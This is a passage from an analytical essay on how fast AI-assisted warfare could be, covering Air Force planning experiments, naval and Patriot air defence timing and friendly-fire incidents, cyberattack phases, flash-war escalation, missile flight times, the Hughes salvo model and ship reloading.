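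Claude added that the software's plans were not necessarily all workable. According to an official account from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), the software was about as accurate as people. In one case the account described, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that Claude sounded more measured than the Air Force's press release of a few days earlier.

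Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander can carry out only one of the 300, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, three times as long as the staff took to write their three plans. More options help only if the software also ranks them well and the commander trusts the ranking.

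The third experiment, whose results the Air Force published in January 2026, required fuller plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Seven teams competed, six from industry and one from the Air Force, and Canadian and British partners also took part, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026). According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were workable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were workable. John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, said the team had seen no hallucinations, or invented facts. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors that planning algorithms had made in other recent Air Force tests.

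Comparing the best of several programs with typical human performance gives the software an advantage. But the gap is so wide that an average program could have done much worse than the best and still beaten the staff. The programs were also early prototypes, so newer ones will probably do better.

### Checking a fast plan

The benefit in practice depends heavily on how long people spend checking. Suppose that a planner needs g minutes to write a plan, someone needs c minutes to check it, and a share v of plans pass. If planners start again after each failure, a workable plan takes on average

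(g + c) / v

minutes. As a rough illustration, take the figures from the third DASH experiment and treat them as the time for one plan, with one minute for the software. Without any checking, people need about 40 minutes for a workable plan and the software needs about one, so the software is 38 times faster. With a ten-minute check the figures become 60 minutes and 11, and the advantage falls to about five times. With a 30-minute check it is about three times.

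If the checks took very long, the advantage would shrink towards a factor of two, all of it from the software's better accuracy. So once software writes plans in seconds, making it more reliable helps more than making it faster, particularly if people come to trust it enough to check less.

Armies may also shorten the checks without good reason. Manson told GZERO Media about an artillery specialist who distrusted Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". He was still formally in the loop, but he had little idea why the system had picked each target. Other software could do some of the checking, for example by comparing each target with a list of protected sites, but it would miss the same sites as the first program if both relied on the same outdated list.

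Husain told C4ISRNET that armies that gave up human control too soon would risk safety, while those that kept too much would lose to faster opponents. If two opposing armies both act on the fear of losing, they may give up human control sooner than either would like.

### Data and damage reports

Target-recognition software can fail when the surroundings change. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. If those figures are the share of detections that were correct, analysts had to check about 1.4 candidates for every real target in Afghanistan and more than three in the Philippines. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused similar problems.

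Fixing an algorithm also takes time. Training one might take 10,000 labelled images, according to the review. Probasco found that the XVIII Airborne Corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, although they could fix some problems sooner. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it, and in some cases operators switched a failing algorithm off. Newer general-purpose models probably need fewer new images, but an enemy who changes camouflage every week could still do so faster than the software can be updated.

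The enemy can also plant false targets. Armies have used inflatable tanks as decoys since the Second World War. The algorithm in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise found one, and in a real war its users might have wasted a missile on it.

After a strike, the attacker has to find out whether it worked. A satellite may not pass over for hours, smoke can hide the target, and a hole in a roof is weak evidence of damage to a bunker underneath. An attacker in a hurry can skip the wait and fire twice at every target, but this uses more weapons. Suppose each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target and there are 1,000 targets. Firing two missiles at each would destroy about 910 targets and use 2,000 missiles. If the attacker instead fires one at each, waits for the damage reports, and fires again only at the 300 or so that survived, it destroys the same number with about 1,300 missiles.

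CSET's *Beyond Targeting* looks at two other processes that stay slow after targeting speeds up: the supply of ammunition to artillery units and the 72-hour cycle for planning air operations. It argues that AI could improve both as much as it improved targeting in the XVIII Airborne Corps. This seems plausible for the air cycle, which is mostly planning, though crews and aircraft would still need time to prepare for each flight. The time needed to move ammunition would limit the gain in supply.

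### Network-centric warfare

Sceptics heard a similar promise in 1998, when the American admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, an adviser to the Pentagon's Joint Staff, proposed "network-centric warfare", also in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. They expected that linking every sensor, commander and weapon would let forces organise themselves from below and act so fast that the enemy would run out of options. The National Academies' 2006 report made the more modest claim that shorter cycles give forces more chances to attack and so to destroy more targets.

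The invasion of Iraq in 2003 tested these ideas on a large scale, with mixed results. Headquarters had a far better picture of the battlefield than in 1991, but units at the front often lost their connections as they moved. David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes an American battalion that seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad, then faced one of the largest Iraqi counterattacks of the war with almost no warning from the network. The battalion still won, thanks to better tanks, training and air support.

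Supporters of hyperwar can reply that the networks of 2003 delivered more information than people could use. Someone still had to look at each image and decide how to respond, which is why a cell for urgent targets needed 2,000 staff. On this view, network-centric warfare disappointed because it sped up everything except human analysis and decisions, and AI now removes that bottleneck.

Scarlet Dragon and DASH support much of this reply. In Scarlet Dragon, a staff of 20 did the work of 2,000, and in DASH, plans took seconds instead of a quarter of an hour. Better radios alone could not have produced these gains. But the trouble at the bridge arose because the information never reached the battalion, not because there were too many images and too few analysts. An AI at headquarters would have had the same problem getting it there.

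Allen and Husain propose putting the software on the drones, so that each can carry on when it loses contact. This would keep individual attacks going under jamming, but hundreds of drones that cannot communicate with one another would struggle to achieve the "perfect coordination" that the theory also requires. Communication links cause the least trouble where the sensor, computer and weapon are on the same ship, as they often are in naval air defence.

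## Air defence and cyberattack: fighting that already runs in seconds

Navies automated air defence decades before the experiments with Maven and DASH, because a ship's crew can have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Parts of a cyberattack also happen faster than anyone can follow. These are the two kinds of fighting that already run at machine speed, so they offer some evidence of how speed affects a war.

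### How a warship defends itself

The main air defence system on American destroyers is Aegis, whose radar can follow more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, explains how the system gets from a radar echo to a launch.

Before a ship deploys, its crew writes a set of if-then rules called doctrine statements. A simplified rule might classify an object as a hostile missile if it is heading for the ship, is flying faster than a given speed and does not return the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft. When the radar picks something up, the ship's air defence system measures its position, height, course and speed, and compares them with the rules. If the object looks hostile, the system works out how to hit it and selects a weapon. When several missiles are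 coming, it also ranks them, broadly by how soon each would hit. It can then fire without human approval.

This is much simpler than the AI of 2026. The crew makes most of its decisions before the fight, as rules that the machine applies. If the ship sails to a region with different threats, the crew should rewrite the rules.

The Phalanx gun fires at missiles that get past the other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it also checks whether it has destroyed them, so one machine completes the whole kill chain.

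The US Navy normally keeps a person in the loop with Aegis. A sailor has to approve each launch, and a switch with a physical key can block the missiles. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule. Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators suggest other reasons for the practice. The operators felt that the decision to kill belonged to the captain, and they did not fully trust the system, partly because they did not understand how the rules interacted and partly because they knew that a radar can miss real objects or report false ones, especially near a coast.

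### How many seconds a crew has

Maiorano, Carr and Bender (1996) put the visual horizon from a ship at normally less than 15 miles, or about 24 kilometres. A missile skimming a few metres above the waves comes into view of the ship's radar at roughly that distance, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a text on naval equipment, describes two types of anti-ship missile, one flying at 0.9 times the speed of sound and the other at twice that speed or more. At twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, the missile arrives in

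24,000 / 680 ≈ 35 seconds

The slower type takes 78 seconds, and a missile at three times the speed of sound takes 24.

The crew cannot spend all 35 seconds deciding, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. If it averages one kilometre a second and has to hit the missile at least five kilometres from the ship, it needs five seconds to get there. The missile covers 3.4 kilometres in that time, so the ship must fire by the time the missile is 8.4 kilometres away. That leaves 23 seconds for the decision.

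The crew has even less time if the ship is to get a second shot after a miss. If it takes two seconds to see the result of the first shot, the crew has to launch the first interceptor within about 11 seconds of the missile's appearance. If a sailor takes 15 seconds to approve the launch, there is no time for a second shot. Assuming each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, that delay lowers the ship's chance of stopping the missile from 91% to 70%. The ship could fire two interceptors at once instead, but it would often waste one of them. The crew would have more time if an aircraft or another ship spotted the missile from further away.

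Well-trained crews can still work at close to this speed. From October 2023, the American destroyer USS Carney defended ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its commander told Stancy (*Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*) that an encounter with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted between nine and 20 seconds. The crew relied on responses it had planned and practised. A large salvo from several directions would be harder to handle, because the crew would have to decide how to respond to each missile in the same few seconds.

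The Carney fought 51 engagements in six months. If each had taken 20 seconds, they would have totalled 17 minutes, though slow drones gave the crew longer. The first day's fighting lasted hours because the Houthis kept launching, and they were still attacking ships when the Carney went home. Faster defences would have protected the ships better, but the length of the campaign depended on how long the Houthis were willing and able to continue.

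### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are easier to make. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for the semi-automatic one. The automatic mode's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then led the Army to trust it too much.

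The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and stopped at least eight. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado. The British defence ministry found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without its crew noticing. People decided to fire, and the American inquiry concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

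Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could recheck the target before the system fired. According to Hawley, this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

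Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period that the Board studied, and two were lost to Patriot, or one for every 20,500 flights. But by Hawley's count Patriot engaged only 11 targets, so 18% of them were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a tiny error rate can produce almost as many false targets as real ones. A hyperwar could have the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands of drones from both sides in the same area.

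Better software would probably have prevented some of these errors, but not all of them. The Board also found that batteries often lacked links to other radars and aircraft that could have corrected their mistakes. Newer ships and longer experience do not rule out such mistakes either. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, as New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts.

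Mistakes made at machine speed can also slow a campaign down. After the F-18 was lost, the Army told its crews to stop using the fully automatic modes. The Board called for more operator control and for safe corridors through which aircraft could return. Each measure takes time or limits where aircraft can fly. A side that trusted its machines completely would avoid the delay, but would have to accept losing some of its own forces to them. ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that designers largely determine, before a weapon enters service, how well people can oversee it. If so, an army that discovers a problem during a short war may be able to do little except switch off the automatic mode.

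### Which parts of a cyberattack are fast

A cyberattack doesn't need anything to fly to its target, but it usually takes far longer to prepare than to carry out. Scharre's guess that a clash in cyberspace would take minutes fits only the last step. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes through the steps of an attack and asks which of them AI could shorten.

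| Work | Rough pace without AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network, downloading malicious software, changing permissions | Seconds or minutes | Very little |
| Finding a flaw, taking a program apart to see how it works, writing code to exploit the flaw | Days to months | Potentially most of the time |
| Getting into a particular network and exploring it unnoticed | Weeks or months | Some of the time, though moving too fast can give the attacker away |
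| Choosing aims, weighing the risks and getting permission | Hours to weeks | Only as much as leaders are willing to delegate |

Large AI models are slow compared with ordinary software, so they do little to speed up the steps in the first row. They save time mainly on work that used to require scarce experts. AI has become much better at this work since Lohn wrote, so the steps in the second row have probably shortened by more than the paper assumed.

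Many of the steps depend on one another, and an attacker may have to repeat some of them. Lohn concludes that any part that stays slow will keep the whole campaign slow, much as a missile's flight time limits how fast a strike can be. The slow part may be getting permission to attack. If leaders take ten days to give it, the attack takes at least ten days, however quickly AI finds the flaw.

Even so, cutting preparation from months to days would give the defender less warning. States now plant malicious software in one another's power grids and other networks in peacetime, partly because they could not prepare an attack quickly enough once a crisis began. Lohn points out that a faster attacker could prepare a cyberattack in time to support an invasion or a missile strike that nobody had expected a month earlier.

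An attacker who does not need any particular target can also gain time by trying many at once. If the chance of getting into one network within a day is p, the chance of getting into at least one of n similar networks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who tries 20 networks, with an independent 10% chance of success on each, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. That may be enough to cause disruption somewhere in a country, but it is much less useful to an attacker who has to switch off a specific radar at 3 a.m.

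Defenders can use the same tools to find their own flaws, and may gain more from them because they start out slower. But installing a repair often takes much longer than writing it. Hospitals and power companies cannot restart their systems every hour, and a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. AI could test repairs faster, but organisations would still have to decide when to interrupt their work to install them.

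### Whether a cyberattack has ever decided a war

No cyberattack has yet decided a war by itself. Attackers have caused serious damage, including billions of dollars in losses from the NotPetya malware in 2017, but the victims generally recovered. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside electricity companies' networks cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

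Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a better test, because a country with skilled hackers had strong reason to use them. Lohn describes cyber's role as somewhat limited and says the Russians preferred conventional weapons. One explanation is that Russia's leaders gave their hackers too little time to prepare. If that is right, AI might have made the attacks more effective. They still might not have made Ukraine surrender, since it kept fighting through far more destructive missile attacks.

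Lohn warns against assuming that cyberattacks will always be mild. The most capable countries have not fought one another directly, so they may have held back their worst attacks. A country that depended on AI for its electricity, transport and army might also recover more slowly than Ukraine did in 2015. But most of the damage is reversible if the equipment survives, and an attacker has to follow up with something else to keep the advantage. In Allen and Husain's imagined attack on a destroyer, hackers blind the ship and drones sink it. Cyberattacks seem most likely to shorten a war by giving other weapons that are already within range minutes or hours to strike.

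### The flash-war argument

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes (Defense One, 2015). According to US regulators, an investment fund had set a program to sell many futures contracts, which are bets on later prices, in proportion to recent trading volume and regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon recovered most of their losses.

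Scharre and others fear a military version, a flash war. Suppose two navies face each other in a crisis, with their drones set to return fire. One drone mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack and shoots. The other side's drones fire back, and the first side's software treats this as the start of an offensive and attacks the drones' base. After the first mistake, each machine may be following its instructions correctly, and neither government has chosen a war.

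A simple model shows what speed contributes. If every attack provokes r attacks in return, the number in the nth round of replies is

rⁿ

If each attack triggers two more (r = 2), one shot leads to 1,024 attacks in the tenth round. That takes ten minutes if each reply takes a minute, but ten hours if officers take an hour to approve each round, which gives the two governments time to speak. With r at 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five attacks in total, however fast the machines are. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on the machines' instructions, but faster replies leave people less time to change them. Real forces could not keep doubling their attacks for long, because ten rounds would use over 2,000 weapons. Replies can also come every minute only if the two sides are close together or fighting in cyberspace.

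Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. Foreign Policy (2018) notes that battlefields lack them. An exchange can impose a halt because all trades pass through its computers and all traders have accepted its rules, and it can cancel trades afterwards. Two countries at war have no such authority above them, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Each country may also fear that the other will use a pause to strike, and jamming may keep an order to stop from reaching the drones.

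A government could still build a limit into its own forces, for example by making its drones stop firing after a fixed number of shots until an officer renewed their permission. This would protect against some accidents but would leave the drones exposed if the enemy's attack were deliberate. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can follow an ambiguous order, such as to defend themselves but not start a war, and doubted that AI would understand it the same way. Current models handle such instructions much better than Aegis's if-then rules do, but nobody has tested them against an enemy's AI in a real crisis.

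There has been no flash war so far. The closest recorded case may be a third Patriot incident in 2003. Montgomery recounts that a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, which fired at the radar and destroyed it. An automated system had prompted the attack, although a pilot made the decision to fire. The exchange stopped there. The radar and the aircraft belonged to the same military, which could find out what had happened and correct it much more easily than two enemies could have.

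### Fear of losing quickly

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a government may escalate on purpose, even without a malfunction, because it fears losing a fast war before it can respond. It might even fall too far behind events to tell that defeat was close. Such a government has reasons to strike first or to let field commanders act without asking. If it has nuclear weapons and fears for their safety, it may consider using them early.

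The same paper describes how automation could give leaders more time. Software that interprets satellite images and radar data could show them within minutes that no surprise attack was under way, when they might otherwise have assumed the worst. More reliable communications would also reduce their fear of losing contact with their forces, so they could wait before acting. Whether leaders end up with more or less time may depend on what each side automates. Faster warning leaves them more of the available time to think, but if both sides also automate their attacks, less time is available. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that helps when one side adopts it can do harm when both do.

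They also note that no war is known to have begun by accident, though unintended escalation has occurred. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record comes from a period when people made nearly all the decisions to attack. The flash-war argument therefore seems a sound warning about how a war could begin and spread.

Rapid escalation gives no reason to expect a quick victory, because escalation usually brings in more forces, more places and sometimes more countries, all of which can make a war longer. In 1914 rapid mobilisation plans helped bring five great powers into the war within a week of Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and the fighting lasted more than four years. Machines might shorten that week to minutes, but the armies would still have to defeat each other.

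## A missile exchange: Paul Scharre's estimate of about ten hours

In December 2025 Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours asked Paul Scharre whether a hyperwar would last hours, days, weeks or months. Scharre gave a different estimate for each kind of fighting. He allowed minutes for cyberspace, based on Russian cyberattacks that had in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, and the two sides might exchange fire for several hours. "Maybe within 10 hours it's all done and the dust settles," he said. A ground invasion would take at least days, and perhaps a couple of weeks.

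Scharre expected one side to have a dominant advantage by the end of the ten hours, in "at least that initial missile salvo". His estimate therefore covers only the opening exchange, and the war could go on afterwards. He did not say how he arrived at the figure, but the speed of the weapons, a model of naval combat and the time ships need to reload allow a rough check.

### Flight times

Scharre's main reason was that AI does not remove the physical limits on moving objects. The table gives approximate flight times for three common types of weapon, assuming each has the range.

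| Weapon | 500 km | 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone at 185 km/h | 2 hours 40 minutes | 11 hours |
| Subsonic cruise missile at 800 km/h | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Ballistic missile | 6 to 7 minutes | 12 minutes |

The drone's speed is roughly that of the Iranian Shahed-136. The cruise missile's speed comes from *The hypersonic imperative*, which reports that American missiles such as the Tomahawk take about an hour to fly 500 miles.

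A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or two and then coasts, like a thrown stone. According to Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a short-range missile on its most efficient path climbs to about a quarter of its range. An object needs √(2h/g) seconds to fall from a height h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and just as long to climb there. With h at a quarter of the range R, the climb and the fall together take

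√(2R/g)

The flight time is 320 seconds for 500 kilometres and 640 seconds for 2,000. It grows with the square root of the distance, so four times the distance takes only twice as long. The rocket's burn adds about a minute and a half, though the missile covers some of the distance in that time.

These figures fit what happened between Iran and Israel in 2024. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel* gives flight times to Israel of 12 minutes for Iran's newer ballistic missiles, about two hours for its cruise missiles and up to nine hours for its drones.

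### Why software does not make missiles much faster

To make a missile faster, engineers have to improve its engine, fuel or heat protection.

A rocket has to carry the fuel that it will burn later, so extra speed becomes expensive quickly. If its exhaust leaves at speed u, then gaining a speed v multiplies the mass it needs at launch by

e^(v/u)

Wright and Tracy use an exhaust speed of 2.8 kilometres a second, which means that adding two kilometres a second to a missile's speed roughly doubles its launch mass. This matters most for missiles carried by aircraft.

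Some cruise missiles avoid part of this problem by taking in air, as a jet engine does. The fastest use scramjets, engines in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, describe how hard it is to burn fuel this way. In the American X-51A test vehicle, the fuel had to mix with the air, ignite and finish burning in the less than a thousandth of a second that the air spent in the combustion chamber. Scramjets that use jet fuel stop producing useful thrust at seven or eight times the speed of sound. Hydrogen would allow higher speeds, but it takes up much more room, and crews have to keep it very cold or under high pressure. Heating also rises with roughly the cube of speed, so doubling a vehicle's speed multiplies the heating it must withstand by about eight.

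A hypersonic cruise missile of this kind could still cover about 1,000 kilometres in 10 to 12 minutes, while a Tomahawk would take an hour and a quarter. But it would be no faster than ballistic missiles, which have flown at hypersonic speeds for decades.

AI may well help engineers design better engines and materials. Scharre expected these improvements to be incremental because aircraft propulsion has advanced slowly, though he may be underestimating AI-assisted engineering. But ballistic missiles are already so fast that making them faster would save little time. If one could cross 2,000 kilometres in six minutes instead of 12, each round of a ten-hour exchange would be only six minutes shorter.

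### From one flight to ten hours

Thirty 20-minute missile flights, one after another, would fit into ten hours. So if both sides use only fast missiles, most of the ten hours must be spent on other things, such as finding out what survived, planning the next attack and getting launchers ready.

AI could shorten a missile exchange by speeding up the checking and planning. Suppose, for illustration, that an exchange has five rounds, each with 20 minutes of flight and 100 minutes of checking and planning, so that it lasts ten hours. If AI cuts the 100 minutes to ten, the exchange lasts two and a half hours. On these assumptions, Scharre's estimate would be too long.

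Ten hours would be too short if the two sides also used slow weapons over long distances, because a single wave of propeller drones needs 11 hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. An attacker who wants everything to arrive together has to launch the slowest weapons first. In April 2024 Iran sent more than 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel over several hours (Krzyzaniak, 2024, *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel*). Because the drones were slow, Israel and its partners had hours to prepare, and they intercepted nearly everything. In its next attack, that October, Iran fired only ballistic missiles, which are harder to stop.

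Ten hours is therefore a reasonable middle figure for an exchange that mixes fast and slow weapons. The length probably ranges from two or three hours to a day.

### The salvo model

Scharre expected attacks with thousands of drones and missiles at once, aimed at targets such as runways, fuel depots and parked aircraft, so that the enemy could not hit back. A model of naval combat helps explain why a few hours of such attacks might be decisive.

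Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, first published the model in 1986 and set it out more fully in a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Hughes (1992), *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*. In the salvo model, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) explains, each side delivers its power in pulses, not in the steady fire that Lanchester assumed. The result of one pulse is

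ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) / hits needed per ship

Missiles "on target" are those that would hit if nothing stopped them. A "lost" ship is one that can no longer fight. Hughes estimated that sinking a ship would take two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it.

Suppose that 80 missiles are on target and two hits put a ship out of action. If the defenders intercept 60 missiles, 20 get through and the fleet loses ten ships. If they intercept 70, the fleet loses five. Intercepting a sixth more missiles halves the fleet's losses.

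The difference grows in the next round, because a lost ship can neither attack nor defend. Suppose fleets A and B each have 20 ships, and every ship fires four missiles a round. Each ship in A can intercept 3.5 missiles and each ship in B three. After the first round, A has 15 ships left and B has ten. In the second round, A fires 60 missiles. B stops 30, and the other 30 are more than enough to disable its last ten ships. B fires 40 missiles, but A can stop 52, so none gets through. Fleet A wins in two rounds because its defence is slightly better.

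The model also shows why both sides would fire so many missiles so early. A fleet that can intercept 60 missiles stops two salvoes of 40 without damage if it has time to reload its defences in between, but it loses ten ships to a single salvo of 80.

Anthony Cowden, another retired US Navy captain, worked through a more detailed case in *Distributed Maritime Operations*. Two fleets of six ships face each other. Each ship carries eight anti-ship missiles and can stop six, using interceptors, a close-range gun, jamming and decoys. If both fleets fire all their missiles at the same time, 12 get through on each side. With 2.64 hits needed for each ship lost, each fleet loses about 4.5 of its six. If every ship in one fleet could decoy one more missile, that fleet's losses would fall by half.

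Cheap improvements such as decoys could therefore matter as much as AI, and so could having more ships. Hughes (1995) found in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* that a fleet with half as many ships as its opponent needs ships that are twice as good at attacking, defending and absorbing hits, all at once, to break even.

### Firing first

In Cowden's example, two equal fleets fight, and one fleet's missiles land before the other has fired. They disable about 4.5 ships. The fleet that struck first can stop all the missiles from the remaining one or two ships, so it loses nothing.

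Hughes saw the same effect in the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, when the planes from one carrier could typically put one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers attacked two before the two could respond, they disabled both and lost none. If the two struck first, they disabled two of the three. Of the 23 carriers that fought in that year's four big carrier battles, 13 ended up out of action.

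AI could affect which fleet fires first by finding the enemy's ships sooner, which both Hughes and Cowden consider the most important part of the fight. It could also help a fleet launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Suppose a salvo needs 12 minutes to reach its target and the defenders detect the launch at once. If they already know where the attacker is but need 20 minutes to plan and approve a reply, many of their ships will be out of action before they can fire. If software cuts that time to one minute, they can launch everything with 11 minutes to spare.

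If only one side has such software, it may win almost without loss. If both have it, they will probably each fire before either salvo lands, and both fleets will suffer heavily. Either exchange would be over quickly, but only the first would produce a clear winner.

Speed matters less to a fleet that cannot coordinate its ships. Cowden also tested spreading ships out, which many naval planners favour to keep an enemy from finding them all. When three of the six ships meet the whole enemy fleet alone, the enemy's defences, which can stop 36 missiles, stop all 24 of theirs, and its salvo disables all three ships. Spreading out helps only if the separated ships can still fire together and the enemy sees only some of them. AI could time a joint attack, but jamming might keep the ships from receiving its instructions.

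### How far to trust the model

Nobody has yet tested the model in the kind of battle it describes. In an article on the Red Sea fighting, the Center for Maritime Strategy noted that no one had attempted a mass missile salvo against a naval force. Hughes cites a 1990 thesis by Thomas Beall, a US Navy lieutenant, which compared similar simple equations with 14 battles from the two world wars. The equations reproduced the results well, but only with information gathered after the battles, such as how many shots had hit and which ships had fired. Cowden calls the equations analytical, not predictive. At Midway in 1942, six bombs sank four carriers, while at Okinawa in 1945, five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink a single destroyer.

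Past hit rates suggest that the example of 80 missiles is at least realistic. The Atlantic Council reports that only 13% of missiles fired at ships with capable defences have hit. At that rate, 80 missiles would produce about ten hits, enough for five ships. It assumes that around 30% of hypersonic missiles would hit, because ships have essentially no effective defence against them. That would mean 24 hits, enough for 12 ships. Wright and Tracy are more sceptical about hypersonic weapons in general, and calculate that the newest Patriot interceptor could probably engage many of them, but they agree that the interceptors on ships may be too slow.

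Hughes warns that when two fleets have a lot of firepower and their ships can absorb few hits, small changes in the numbers can reverse the result, and the stronger side does not reliably win. Modern warships fit this description. His model therefore supports the first half of Scharre's estimate, that an exchange could produce a lopsided result within hours, better than it supports any forecast of the winner. An AI planner would also have difficulty predicting the winner, because it could not know beforehand how well the enemy's defences work.

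### Reloading

A fleet that has fired its missiles may need weeks to reload before it can fight another round. American destroyers and cruisers fire most of their missiles from vertical tubes built into the deck, which crews normally refill in port with a crane. During the campaign against the Houthis, ships had to leave the Red Sea for weeks to reload, according to The War Zone's *Navy Warships Have To Leave Red Sea Fight For Weeks To Reload*. Carlos Del Toro, then the Navy secretary, called this "a real challenge" and expected it to be worse in a war with China because of the distances in the Pacific. Shephard Media's *US Navy testing mid-ocean missile restocking system in case of conflict* puts the trip back to the United States at three weeks. Using the Australian port of Darwin might cut it to about five days, if no enemy ships were in the way.

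These gaps soon take up more time than the fighting. Three ten-hour exchanges take 30 hours. With two gaps of five days between them, the campaign lasts about 11 days, and with two gaps of three weeks, it lasts about 43 days. If AI halved the length of every exchange, the campaign would be 15 hours shorter.

Holding some missiles back would allow a second round sooner but would weaken the first. Cowden sees little reason to do it, since a fleet often needs all its missiles to overwhelm the enemy's defences.

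The US Navy is trying to shorten the gap by reloading at sea. NAVSEA's *Warfare Center Collaboration leads to the Navy's First At-sea Reloading* (December 2024) reported the first successful demonstration on a warship under way. DVIDS's *NAVELSG Supports High-End Combat Logistics During Large Scale Exercise 2025* describes a 2025 exercise in which a destroyer practised taking on missiles from a crane ship anchored alongside. The equipment is not yet in regular use. Maritime Reporter (October 2025) wrote that the Navy wanted it in the fleet in two to three years, the same estimate Del Toro had given before leaving office that January.

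Even with this equipment, a crew would need 32 hours to fill a destroyer's 96 tubes, assuming a plausible 20 minutes per missile. A supply ship also has to reach the fleet safely, and nearby ports may be under attack. Taylor (2026) reports in *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* that Iranian strikes on American bases and infrastructure in the region during the 2026 war forced the US Navy to rethink how it supplied ships at sea.

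Forces on land can often reload much faster. A missile truck can collect more missiles from a nearby depot, and a bomber can return to base and fly again the next day. In June 2025 Iran fired 22 waves of missiles at Israel in twelve days, according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Twelve Days of Inferno*. That is about one wave every 13 hours. Such forces could keep exchanging fire with only short breaks until one side ran out of missiles or launchers. Scharre's estimate of ten hours fits best where each side fires most of its ready missiles in a single burst, as two fleets far from their ports probably would.

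### What happens after the exchange

Scharre did not think machines could settle a war by fighting each other. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he said "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". He described war as negotiation by violence, in which the outcome often depends on which side will endure its losses for longer. He admitted that he too had expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within 30 days, because he had counted weapons but left out morale, leadership and the will to fight.

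He also mentioned an opposing argument by Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy. Defenders have often had the stronger will to fight, because they care more about their homeland than invaders do. Drones would fight equally hard on both sides, so attackers might win more easily. Scharre was not sure this was right. The argument seems more plausible for battles than for the decision to surrender, which people would still make.

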